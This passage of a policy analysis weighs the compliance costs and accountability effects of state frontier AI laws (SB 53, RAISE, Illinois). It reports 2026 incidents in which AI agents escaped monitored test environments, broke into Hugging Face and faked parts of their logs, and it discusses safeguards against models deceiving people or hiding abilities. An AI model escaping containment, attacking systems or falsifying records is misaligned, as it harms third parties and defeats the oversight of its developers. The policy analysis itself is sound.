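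Most of the work a developer does to comply with one state's law also counts in the others. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized", and their shared definitions let a developer write one framework and reuse one set of assessments. The remaining duplication is mostly clerical. New York requires a new disclosure statement every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if ownership or other details change. A developer also has to send its quarterly summaries of risks from internal use to three agencies, unless it arranges a different schedule with them. These tasks might take a few weeks of a lawyer's time. In the hypothetical budgets, the Illinois audit costs more than all these tasks combined, but it isn't duplication because no other state requires one.

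All three states allow a developer to follow an equivalent federal standard instead, but in California and New York this covers only incident reporting. That saves developers little, since incident reports are rare and short. New York also requires the developer to send it a copy of every incident report that goes to federal authorities. The Illinois provision applies to the whole act. A developer that meets a designated federal standard, which must include audits, complies with the act to the extent that the standard covers the same requirements.

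Congress could remove the duplication by overriding the state laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte's office described as a way to gather comments before introducing a bill. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that generally applicable laws would still apply, as would rules on how companies distribute, offer or use AI products.

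The Forum expects the three frontier laws to be among the most affected. The line between regulating development and regulating products would still be hard to draw. A state rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human would probably survive, because it concerns a product already on the market. But if the rule required developers to retrain their models, a company could argue that it regulates development. Lawyers would probably spend much of the three years arguing about such cases, and their fees would offset part of the saving.

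The draft would replace the state duties with similar federal ones. Large developers would still publish frameworks, and incident reports would be due within 15 days, as in California. Smaller developers would gain, because a company with revenue of $50 million or less would not count as a frontier developer. But a licensed outside organisation would have to audit each large developer within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would also judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

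A single national rule wouldn't necessarily be cheaper than three state laws that already match. If the federal act removed the state fees and a third of the legal work but doubled the cost of the audit, the smaller developer's total in the hypothetical budgets would fall from $7.5 million to $7.4 million, and the larger one's would rise from $24.9 million to $25.6 million.

The draft also differs in who pays the regulator. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that taxpayers would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. New York and Illinois charge large developers a pro rata share of their offices' costs, and Illinois adds any deficit from earlier years. The Illinois bill doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. The difference hardly matters for a $2 million office. But if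 eight developers split $100 million equally, each would owe $12.5 million. For the smaller developer, that is 2.5% of revenue and more than its entire compliance budget. A state that wants a well-staffed regulator would do better to charge by revenue.

The draft had still not been formally introduced when California's new legislative session opened in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Developers therefore have to plan for the state laws, and California lawmakers are proposing stricter ones.

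### Delay

Delay can cost more than everything else in the hypothetical budgets. Suppose a new model would raise each developer's revenue by 10%. Each week of delay would cost the $20 billion developer about $38 million in sales, well above its $24.9 million compliance budget for the year. The smaller developer would lose about $1 million a week, so its losses would match its annual budget after nearly eight weeks. As a share of revenue, the weekly loss is the same for both.

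Unlike fixed costs, delay therefore doesn't automatically favour large companies. But a small developer may be less able to wait. If it has six months of cash left and its only new model is two months late, it could run out of money before the sales come in, whereas a large company can keep selling its older models. Both may recover some of the lost sales, because some customers will buy the model when it is released.

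None of the three state laws sets a waiting period or requires an official to approve a release. They can still delay a release through the promises in a developer's own framework, and the EU Code can do so through the assessment it requires before release. Testing can often run alongside other preparations, so a developer that tests for 20 business days may lose fewer than 20 days of sales.

The best-known delays of 2026 were mostly the companies' own choice. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that its largest planned run of that training stayed on hold afterwards while smaller work continued. OpenAI paused again in September. It said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier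 research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Attributing all of that to regulation would greatly overstate the burden of the laws.

OpenAI held back some internal work on its Astra model after deciding that the model had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. If a company has promised in its published framework to stop at such a threshold, the pause is both voluntary and required under SB 53.

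A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. A Google DeepMind employee argued to Business Insider that only the leading companies are in a position to ease off, and asked whether xAI would ever do so voluntarily. A legal pause that bound every developer would still cost them sales, but it would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

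California may consider such a power. Newsweek reports that AB 1 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. A second bill, SB 27, would let the office limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier research and delay their internal use of models that automate AI research. If either passed, delay could become by far the largest burden of complying with state law. Newsweek also reports that the Great American AI Act, as drafted, could conflict with some of these proposals.

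### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Some critics think the leading companies want stricter rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. The argument resurfaced on 21 August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had declined to support until Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

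Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to more developers. New entrants would need staff, monitoring technology and review committees before they had much income. OpenAI had made a similar point to Newsom a year earlier, while lobbying for fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

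The timing of the request adds to the suspicion. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to build better monitoring and containment anyway, so a law requiring them would cost it little extra, while its competitors would have to catch up. The request also came in the final days of the legislative session, when it wasn't clear that lawmakers could act on it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for rules had tried less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws.

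The request would still close a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying on the bill and mocked its claim to have supported SB 53, welcomed this proposal because policymakers often don't realise that a model can be dangerous before release. OpenAI has also backed the laws in New York and Illinois, including the Illinois audit, which will cost it money and expose it to criticism. Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they give OpenAI an advantage.

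The moat argument applies less to startups than to developers just above the revenue threshold. If the new duties covered only large frontier developers, a startup with $20 million in revenue would be exempt, and a strict law might help it by slowing its larger competitors. A developer that had just passed $500 million would be at a disadvantage. If monitoring cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of that developer's revenue, compared with 0.025% for the company with $20 billion in revenue. Legislators could reduce this disadvantage by phasing in the expensive duties between, say, $500 million and $2 billion, or by paying for monitoring tools that every developer could use. If they lowered the revenue threshold without doing either, Kimura's warning would be much more convincing.

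## What accountability the duties have produced

Spending on compliance makes a developer more accountable only if it has some effect, such as an outsider learning a fact the company would have kept quiet, or the company keeping a promise it would otherwise have dropped. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned, recommended disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and the reporting of harmful events. The report's principles and the text of the laws suggest five routes to accountability, each of which should leave different evidence.

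| Route | Evidence that it works | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders learn something new** | Someone acts on a fact that the company published or filed only because it had to | More documents, or longer ones |
| **Published promises become enforceable** | A developer delays a release to keep its promise, or pays a penalty for breaking it | A framework on a website |
| **Staff gain standing to object** | An employee reports a danger, someone fixes it, and the employee keeps her job | An internal hotline |
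| **Regulators can act** | An official obtains records and uses them to change what a company does | A power that nobody has used |
| **The industry learns from failures** | One company fixes a weakness because another reported it | A large collection of reports |

As with compliance costs, a law should be credited only with the accountability it adds. OpenAI was already publishing a safety framework before SB 53 took effect, so its having one now is weak evidence that the law had an effect.

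### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

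OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it released with the model. Using tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

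The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's highest scores on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the same documents, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. It may have acted in good faith, but to find out, an investigator would want to know how OpenAI's staff read the rule before they knew the model's score. If they had always thought it required both conditions, there should be emails or meeting notes to prove it, though outsiders can't get those without a subpoena. If that reading first appeared after the score, it would look more like a change to the framework, a change that SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify.

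The complaint has had no public outcome. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and ten months later it has announced no finding or penalty. The attack on Hugging Face in July doesn't settle the dispute either, because those agents ran on later models.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". He is the accuser, but the episode suggests that even a low standard can be hard to enforce if a company words it loosely. The law did make some difference. OpenAI responded to the accusation in specific terms, probably in part because a broken promise could now cost it up to $1 million.

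### The first year of SB 53

No critical safety incident report or penalty under SB 53 has become public. The absence of penalties is more informative, because the attorney general would have to sue to obtain one, whereas incident reports are confidential and the state may have received some. Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's listing for the yearly summary of incidents, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and shows nothing filed so far.

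At the 10 August hearing on the Hugging Face attack, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's reporting thresholds when the law passed, so legislators had reason to expect few reports at first. She added, according to Mission Local, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Her remark isn't a finding that companies are breaking the law. Anyone can check whether a large developer has published a framework and a report on its latest model, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows the framework or has kept quiet about an incident it should have reported. Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee that oversees the law, and state officials may share incident reports with the Legislature, so if she couldn't tell whether companies were complying, the public had little chance of knowing.

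In December her office still considered it unclear whether companies had been required to report any of the year's incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Her new bill, AB 1, would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require companies to disclose incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody and so wouldn't meet even the lower threshold.

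### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in late summer. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, while his department continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed a lawsuit on 16 November.

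The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its title page, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against a danger to the community at large. California cities and counties used nuisance law against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

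The older laws let Bonta ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. He also doesn't have to show that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. But the fines may be smaller, because the Unfair Competition Law allows at most $2,500 per violation. It would take 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted them. Bonta could still use SB 53 in the case, because a breach of another statute can support a claim of unfair competition.

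Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure, constantly monitored environments, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This second allegation is close to what SB 53 punishes, and it suggests that some safety promises were enforceable before SB 53. A policy can mislead the public only if people outside the company have read it, so by forcing developers to publish their policies, SB 53 gives prosecutors more statements to hold them to, even under other laws.

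During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. The number is hard to interpret without OpenAI's definition of losing control, and some of the episodes may have been trivial. The state learned of them through an investigation under general law, while SB 53's reporting system may not have produced any reports on the same events.

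Bonta says OpenAI answered even his subpoena mostly with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and he accuses it of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The complaint gives only the prosecutor's side, and no court has ruled on any of its claims.

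Bommasani and colleagues predicted that officials could often use existing powers against dangers that an incident-reporting system uncovered. Bonta did use existing powers, but the danger came to light through Hugging Face, journalists and OpenAI's own announcements rather than through such a system.

Private groups have also turned to the Unfair Competition Law, since only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the *New York Times*, the BBC and ABC News for its account of the year's incidents. Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult.

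SB 53 has probably influenced lawmakers more than developers so far. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law did not bring the summer's escapes to light, and the state government responded to that failure. On 18 November, Governor Newsom proposed that the state set minimum standards itself, require independent testing, widen incident reporting and gain the power to shut down a model in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). The state could learn from the failure only because other sources had revealed what the law missed.

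### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person able to report a danger before it causes harm. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report such dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

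These protections are strong for the people they cover, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The final law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes safety researchers but excludes contractors hired to red-team the model. It probably also excludes an accountant who notices that the company has cancelled the outside tests it promised.

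SB 53 also requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that a catastrophic risk is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an engineer had warned in June that OpenAI's test environment was leaking, SB 53 might not have protected her unless the leak broke a promise in the company's framework or threatened dozens of lives. California's general whistleblower law covers far more workers, but it mainly protects reports that someone has broken a law, and a company can create a serious danger without breaking one.

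Calling the whistleblower protections an "illusion" therefore seems too strong for safety staff but about right for many of the people around them. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the protections have worked. The attorney general must publish anonymised annual totals of whistleblower reports, starting in January 2027.

Staff have objected in public. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety in September. Neither the letter nor the resignation depended on SB 53. When someone resigns over safety, the company also loses the person best placed to notice the next problem, so an effective legal channel would ideally lead to fewer resignations.

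### When the company decides whether a rule applies

One year of evidence from a handful of companies is too little to show whether a law like SB 53 changes conduct. Researchers have studied older disclosure and audit duties for longer, and their findings vary widely.

New York City's law on hiring software is the most discouraging example. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use such software to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

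Employers that posted no audit weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. These employers may have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

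The same discretion could make the software look fairer in published audits than it is. Auditors compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 0.84, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Nearly every audit the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been mostly fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

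The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Data breach laws leave companies less discretion. California's, in effect since 2003, requires a company to notify people when an unauthorised person obtains their unencrypted personal information. Other states adopted such laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare states before and after adoption in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). Using consumers' reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

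That is a modest effect, and the estimate could be too high or too low, because many victims never report identity theft and a notification letter may prompt some to do so. But people who were notified could protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and companies could avoid the duty by encrypting their data, which also protected their customers. Incident laws for AI create a worse incentive, because the easiest way for developers to have nothing to report is to monitor less.

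New York's main problem applies only partly to AI. A large frontier developer can't quietly decide that it isn't one, because its revenue and the scale of its training are hard to hide, and there are so few such companies that a missing framework would be noticed within days. Developers still have discretion in incident reports and in disputes over what a framework means. OpenAI's interpretation of its own rule in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex had much the same effect as an employer's decision that its software was out of scope.

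### When an outsider checks the answer

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires listed US companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, which are the checks that keep the accounts accurate, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor give an opinion on the controls. Smaller ones don't have to, so researchers can estimate what the auditor adds.

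In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that the exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of those companies had weak controls that they didn't disclose or fix, which lowered their later earnings by an estimated $719 million. Investors were also slow to learn of the problems, which delayed an estimated $935 million fall in the companies' market value. The estimates are rough because the researchers had to infer how many companies were hiding weaknesses, but they suggest that a company's self-assessment is much less reliable when nobody checks it.

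*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) reached a less favourable conclusion. It compared companies just large enough to have to comply with those just below the threshold, and found that compliance made reported earnings more cautious but on balance reduced the small companies' market value. Timing explains some of the difference, because the study covered the first years of the law, before regulators simplified the auditing standard in 2007. Early audits under a new law may be the worst value, and these could include Illinois's first AI audits in 2028.

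The comparison with AI has a serious weakness. When financial controls fail, the company often has to correct its accounts eventually, so researchers and regulators can learn which audits missed something. An AI developer with poor safeguards might go years without a visible failure and then have a disastrous one. AI auditors also don't yet have a regulator that inspects their work, as financial auditors do.

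### When honesty is expensive

Under the same law, only a minority of companies that corrected their accounts because of weak controls had disclosed the weakness beforehand (Rice and Weber, 2012). *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found that class-action lawsuits and the departure of managers and auditors were more likely at the companies that had disclosed the weakness than at those that had not. Disclosure gives plaintiffs' lawyers the evidence they need that managers knew about the problem.

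AI developers could similarly conclude from Bonta's lawsuit that disclosure is risky, because he uses OpenAI's own admission of more than 80 losses of control against it. But he also accuses OpenAI of saying too little, so they could instead conclude that withholding information is risky. If OpenAI had answered the subpoena fully, it might have faced a milder complaint, or one with far more evidence.

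Aviation deals with this by keeping the work of learning from incidents separate from punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

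The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out alerts. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

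The programme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so aviation workers clearly trust it. Its effect on safety is much harder to measure. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but airlines also adopted collision-avoidance systems, better ground-proximity warnings and new training over the same period. Receiving many reports also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses them. In 2009 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA wasn't getting the full benefit of a related programme for airline employees, partly because it did too little to analyse the reports nationally.

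Some features of NASA's incident reporting system for aviation would transfer well to AI. Developers test their models in similar ways, so a near miss at one company could easily recur as an accident at another, and a body without enforcement powers could collect the reports. Anonymity wouldn't transfer, because NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands but there are only a handful of frontier developers. An AI version would have to rely on legal protection instead of secrecy. It would have to protect companies as well as individuals, and protecting a company is harder to justify to the public when it stands to profit from the risk it took.

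### What can be measured with so few companies

Romanosky and colleagues could compare dozens of states, and the Sarbanes–Oxley researchers could compare thousands of companies. There will be too few frontier developers for anyone to do the same. If eight developers each had a 20% chance of a serious escape in any year, the probability of a year with no serious escapes would be 17%. A law that cut each developer's chance to 10% would raise that probability to 43%. Whether an escape occurred in a single year would therefore be only weak evidence of whether the law was working.

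Frontier developers are few enough to examine individually. New York City couldn't inspect every employer, but a competent office could read every frontier developer's framework, follow each major release and ask what the company would have done without the law. Records showing that a developer delayed a model from March to May because its framework required another round of tests would be better evidence of the law's effect than a decade of incident counts.

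California's first official figures on incidents and whistleblowers are both due on 1 January 2027. They may be little more than two numbers. A zero would be hard to interpret because it could mean that nothing reportable happened, that companies read the rules in their own favour, or that the people who knew didn't feel safe speaking up.

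## Weighing cost against accountability

Nobody knows how much these laws have reduced the risk of a disaster, but anyone can work out how much they would have to reduce it to cover their cost. Economists call this a break-even test. A duty passes if:

**yearly fall in the probability of a disaster × damage from the disaster > yearly cost of the duty**

Suppose the testing, assessment and reporting duties together cost the industry $50 million a year, or $6.25 million for each of eight developers, which is in line with the added costs in the hypothetical budgets. If a disaster would cause $1 billion in damage, the duties would have to lower its yearly probability by 5 percentage points to cover their cost, for example from 8% to 3%. If it would cause $100 billion, a reduction of 0.05 points would be enough, which is equivalent to preventing one such disaster every 2,000 years on average.

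| Damage from the disaster | Fall needed if the duties cost $50 million a year | Fall needed if they cost $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| **$1 billion** | 5 points | 50 points |
| **$10 billion** | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| **$100 billion** | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |
| **$1 trillion** | 0.005 points | 0.05 points |

The size of the existing risk limits how much a law can save. If a $1 billion disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a law that prevented every one would save an average of $20 million a year, less than half of what the law costs. But the same duties might prevent disasters of several sizes, which would add to the savings. Lowering the annual probability of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point is worth $10 million a year, and lowering that of a $100 billion disaster by 0.04 percentage points is worth $40 million a year. Together, these savings would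 cover the law's cost.

If the possible loss is large enough, almost any duty passes this test. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a $50 million duty would only have to lower the probability of losing a year's output by about one in two million. Even a pointless form could pass if its supporters claimed a tiny chance that it would help. The test is more useful when applied to one duty at a time. If the Illinois audit cost developers $10 million a year in total, its supporters would have to argue that it lowers the annual probability of a $100 billion disaster by at least 0.01 percentage points beyond what the other duties achieve. They should also be able to explain why the $10 million wouldn't do more good elsewhere.

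### Deaths, delays and information

The formula counts deaths only if they are given a dollar value. US agencies routinely assign one, generally somewhat more than $10 million per death prevented. At $10 million, a disaster that killed 10,000 people would count as a $100 billion loss even if it destroyed no property. The state laws imply a rough value of $20 million per death or serious injury, since they treat 50 of them as comparable to $1 billion in damage.

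Even with a price on lives, the formula leaves out who bears the risk. The developer pays for compliance and earns the profits from its model, while most of the people who might die have no connection to the developer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that the public has a right to understand what AI companies are building so that people can prepare or give their views. Someone who accepts that would want some disclosure even if it didn't make a disaster any less likely.

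Delayed benefits count against the laws. The libertarian Cato Institute argues for restraint in state and local AI rules because of their opportunity costs, the benefits people miss when a rule slows or prevents something useful. If each year's new models were worth $10 billion a year more to their users than the old ones, and the duties delayed them by a week, users would lose about $192 million, nearly four times the assumed compliance cost. To justify both losses, the duties would have to reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.24 percentage points, up from 0.05 for compliance alone. None of the state laws requires such a delay, though a developer's own framework might.

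The information these requirements produce counts in their favour. Suppose legislators later decide whether to impose a much stricter rule, and the wrong decision would cost $2 billion. If several years of reports made them 5 percentage points more likely to decide correctly, the information would be worth $100 million. Brookings describes disclosure under SB 53 as the "information infrastructure" for future AI policy. The value of this information depends on the quality of the reports, and a few anonymised totals would contribute very little.

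### Why nobody can measure the fall

No $100 billion AI disaster has occurred, so researchers cannot calculate the starting probability from past events. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are. If the true probability is 1% a year, a law that just broke even would lower it to 0.95%. Under the standard calculation used earlier for the laboratory trial, researchers would need about 600,000 years of records with the law and another 600,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

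Other changes would also obscure the law's effect. Developers replace their models every few months, and several tightened their security after the escapes of 2026 for reasons that had little to do with state law. The duties could raise the probability slightly if they moved safety engineers from testing to writing documents.

Breaking the estimate into steps is more practical. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of overlooking a flaw that could cause a disaster, the duties have a 25% chance of leading someone to find and fix it, and an unfixed flaw has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The duties would then lower the yearly chance of disaster by 0.05 percentage points (2% × 25% × 10%), exactly enough to break even.

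All three numbers are invented, but people who disagree about the law could at least identify which one they dispute. The escapes of 2026 offer some evidence of how often developers overlook flaws, though most such flaws couldn't cause a disaster. The Illinois audits may show how often an outsider finds something the company missed. The chance that an unfixed flaw leads to a disaster will probably remain the most disputed number.

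### Are the duties worth it?

Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early could entrench rules that don't work, and waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. Their solution is to "trust but verify". Because companies have much of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

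The case for trusting companies' expertise is stronger than the evidence that California can verify their claims, because SB 53 requires no audit and gives officials no right to test a model. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Michael Chen is at the state office that receives incident reports, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is at OpenAI. Readers should know that the argument's supporters have these ties to the companies and the state, though the ties don't refute it.

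Rinehart's think tank, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), also offers qualified support, although it prefers light regulation. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because prescriptive rules can't keep up with changes in AI. The same reasoning counts against detailed technical requirements.

Rinehart worries more about cost. He wants policymakers to "grapple with a realistic estimate of economic burden", especially because AI's risks are uncertain and the costs may fall disproportionately on smaller innovators. He accepts that the costs may be justified. In a 2025 AEI article about a California bill on automated decisions, he objected to the assumption that mandatory human oversight improves outcomes "regardless of cost or context".

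That objection is fair to raise against any mandate, and supporters of the frontier laws should be able to explain what each duty is likely to prevent. But Rinehart's largest estimates are for California's privacy rules, so they are of little use in judging what the frontier laws cost.

The free-market think tank R Street is more hostile. It includes New York's RAISE Act in its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of state AI laws it considers especially harmful, and warns of "mountains of paperwork". In the hypothetical budgets, though, paperwork costs less than testing and permanent staff, and developers would pay for much of that testing and staffing anyway.

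Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as regulating the models, and that developers can't manage that risk alone. A power company can often secure its own network more cheaply than a developer can make a model that can't attack it. But only the developer knows what an unreleased model can do, so the power company may need the developer's warning to prepare in time.

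Other critics think the state laws are too weak for existing risks. After the attack on Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena predicted that most incidents would go unreported and that governments would be "repeatedly surprised". Wheeler (2026) argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the public can't rely on companies to regulate themselves in its interest.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call the RAISE Act an important step but say it doesn't enable New York to effectively monitor risks from AI agents and open models. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer might never find out. Matias and Zhang would therefore extend reporting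 to companies that build on and deploy models, and judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and setting as well as by computing power. Their proposal would address far more of the danger, but it would also apply to far more companies, so the $50 million estimate would no longer apply.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent escapes on faulty test environments rather than on models outsmarting people. He thinks years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If so, requiring developers to follow those standards might prevent more incidents per dollar than requiring another report, though Thallam also suggests that Congress could set up incident reporting.

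The same law can be both too weak and too expensive. If it costs $50 million a year and changes nothing, all of that money is wasted. A law that costs $150 million a year but lowers the annual probability of a $100 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points saves an expected $300 million a year, twice its cost. Critics who want a cheaper law and critics who want a stronger one could therefore both support changes that make each report more useful.

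The cost may also fall without any change in the law. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. That would make stricter rules easier to afford. But letting a model write its own risk assessment would be risky, especially given that the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their logs.

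### When to report, and how much

The state laws tie many disclosures to the release of a new model. Arnold and Llerena find periodic reports increasingly attractive because such reports save time and staff don't have to rush an assessment to meet a launch date. Periodic reports can also cover models that only employees use.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that periodically assessing a whole company appears "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. METR isn't a neutral judge, since it would probably carry out some of these assessments, but it has tried the method in a pilot with four leading developers, examining their most capable internal models and how each company used and monitored AI.

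The drawback of reporting on a fixed schedule is that a dangerous model may appear just after a report. If reports are due every three months, officials might not hear about the model until the next one. A law could require an extra report whenever a model is much more capable than the previous one, but someone would have to define "much more capable".

Officials need to hear about an incident quickly, but the engineers who know most about it are busy containing it. The short notice that Arnold and Llerena propose would let the engineers contain the incident before writing anything longer, and the law could require a full report only when officials ask for one. Suppose a notice takes two hours to write and a full report takes 200. If developers send 100 notices and officials request ten full reports, the total is 2,200 hours, compared with 20,000 for 100 full reports. But officials would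 have to choose those ten incidents with very little information, and may choose badly.

A later report is useful only if the evidence still exists. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. The state could require a developer to preserve its logs from the day it discovers an incident. Storing the logs would add some cost, and sensitive ones would need protection from theft.

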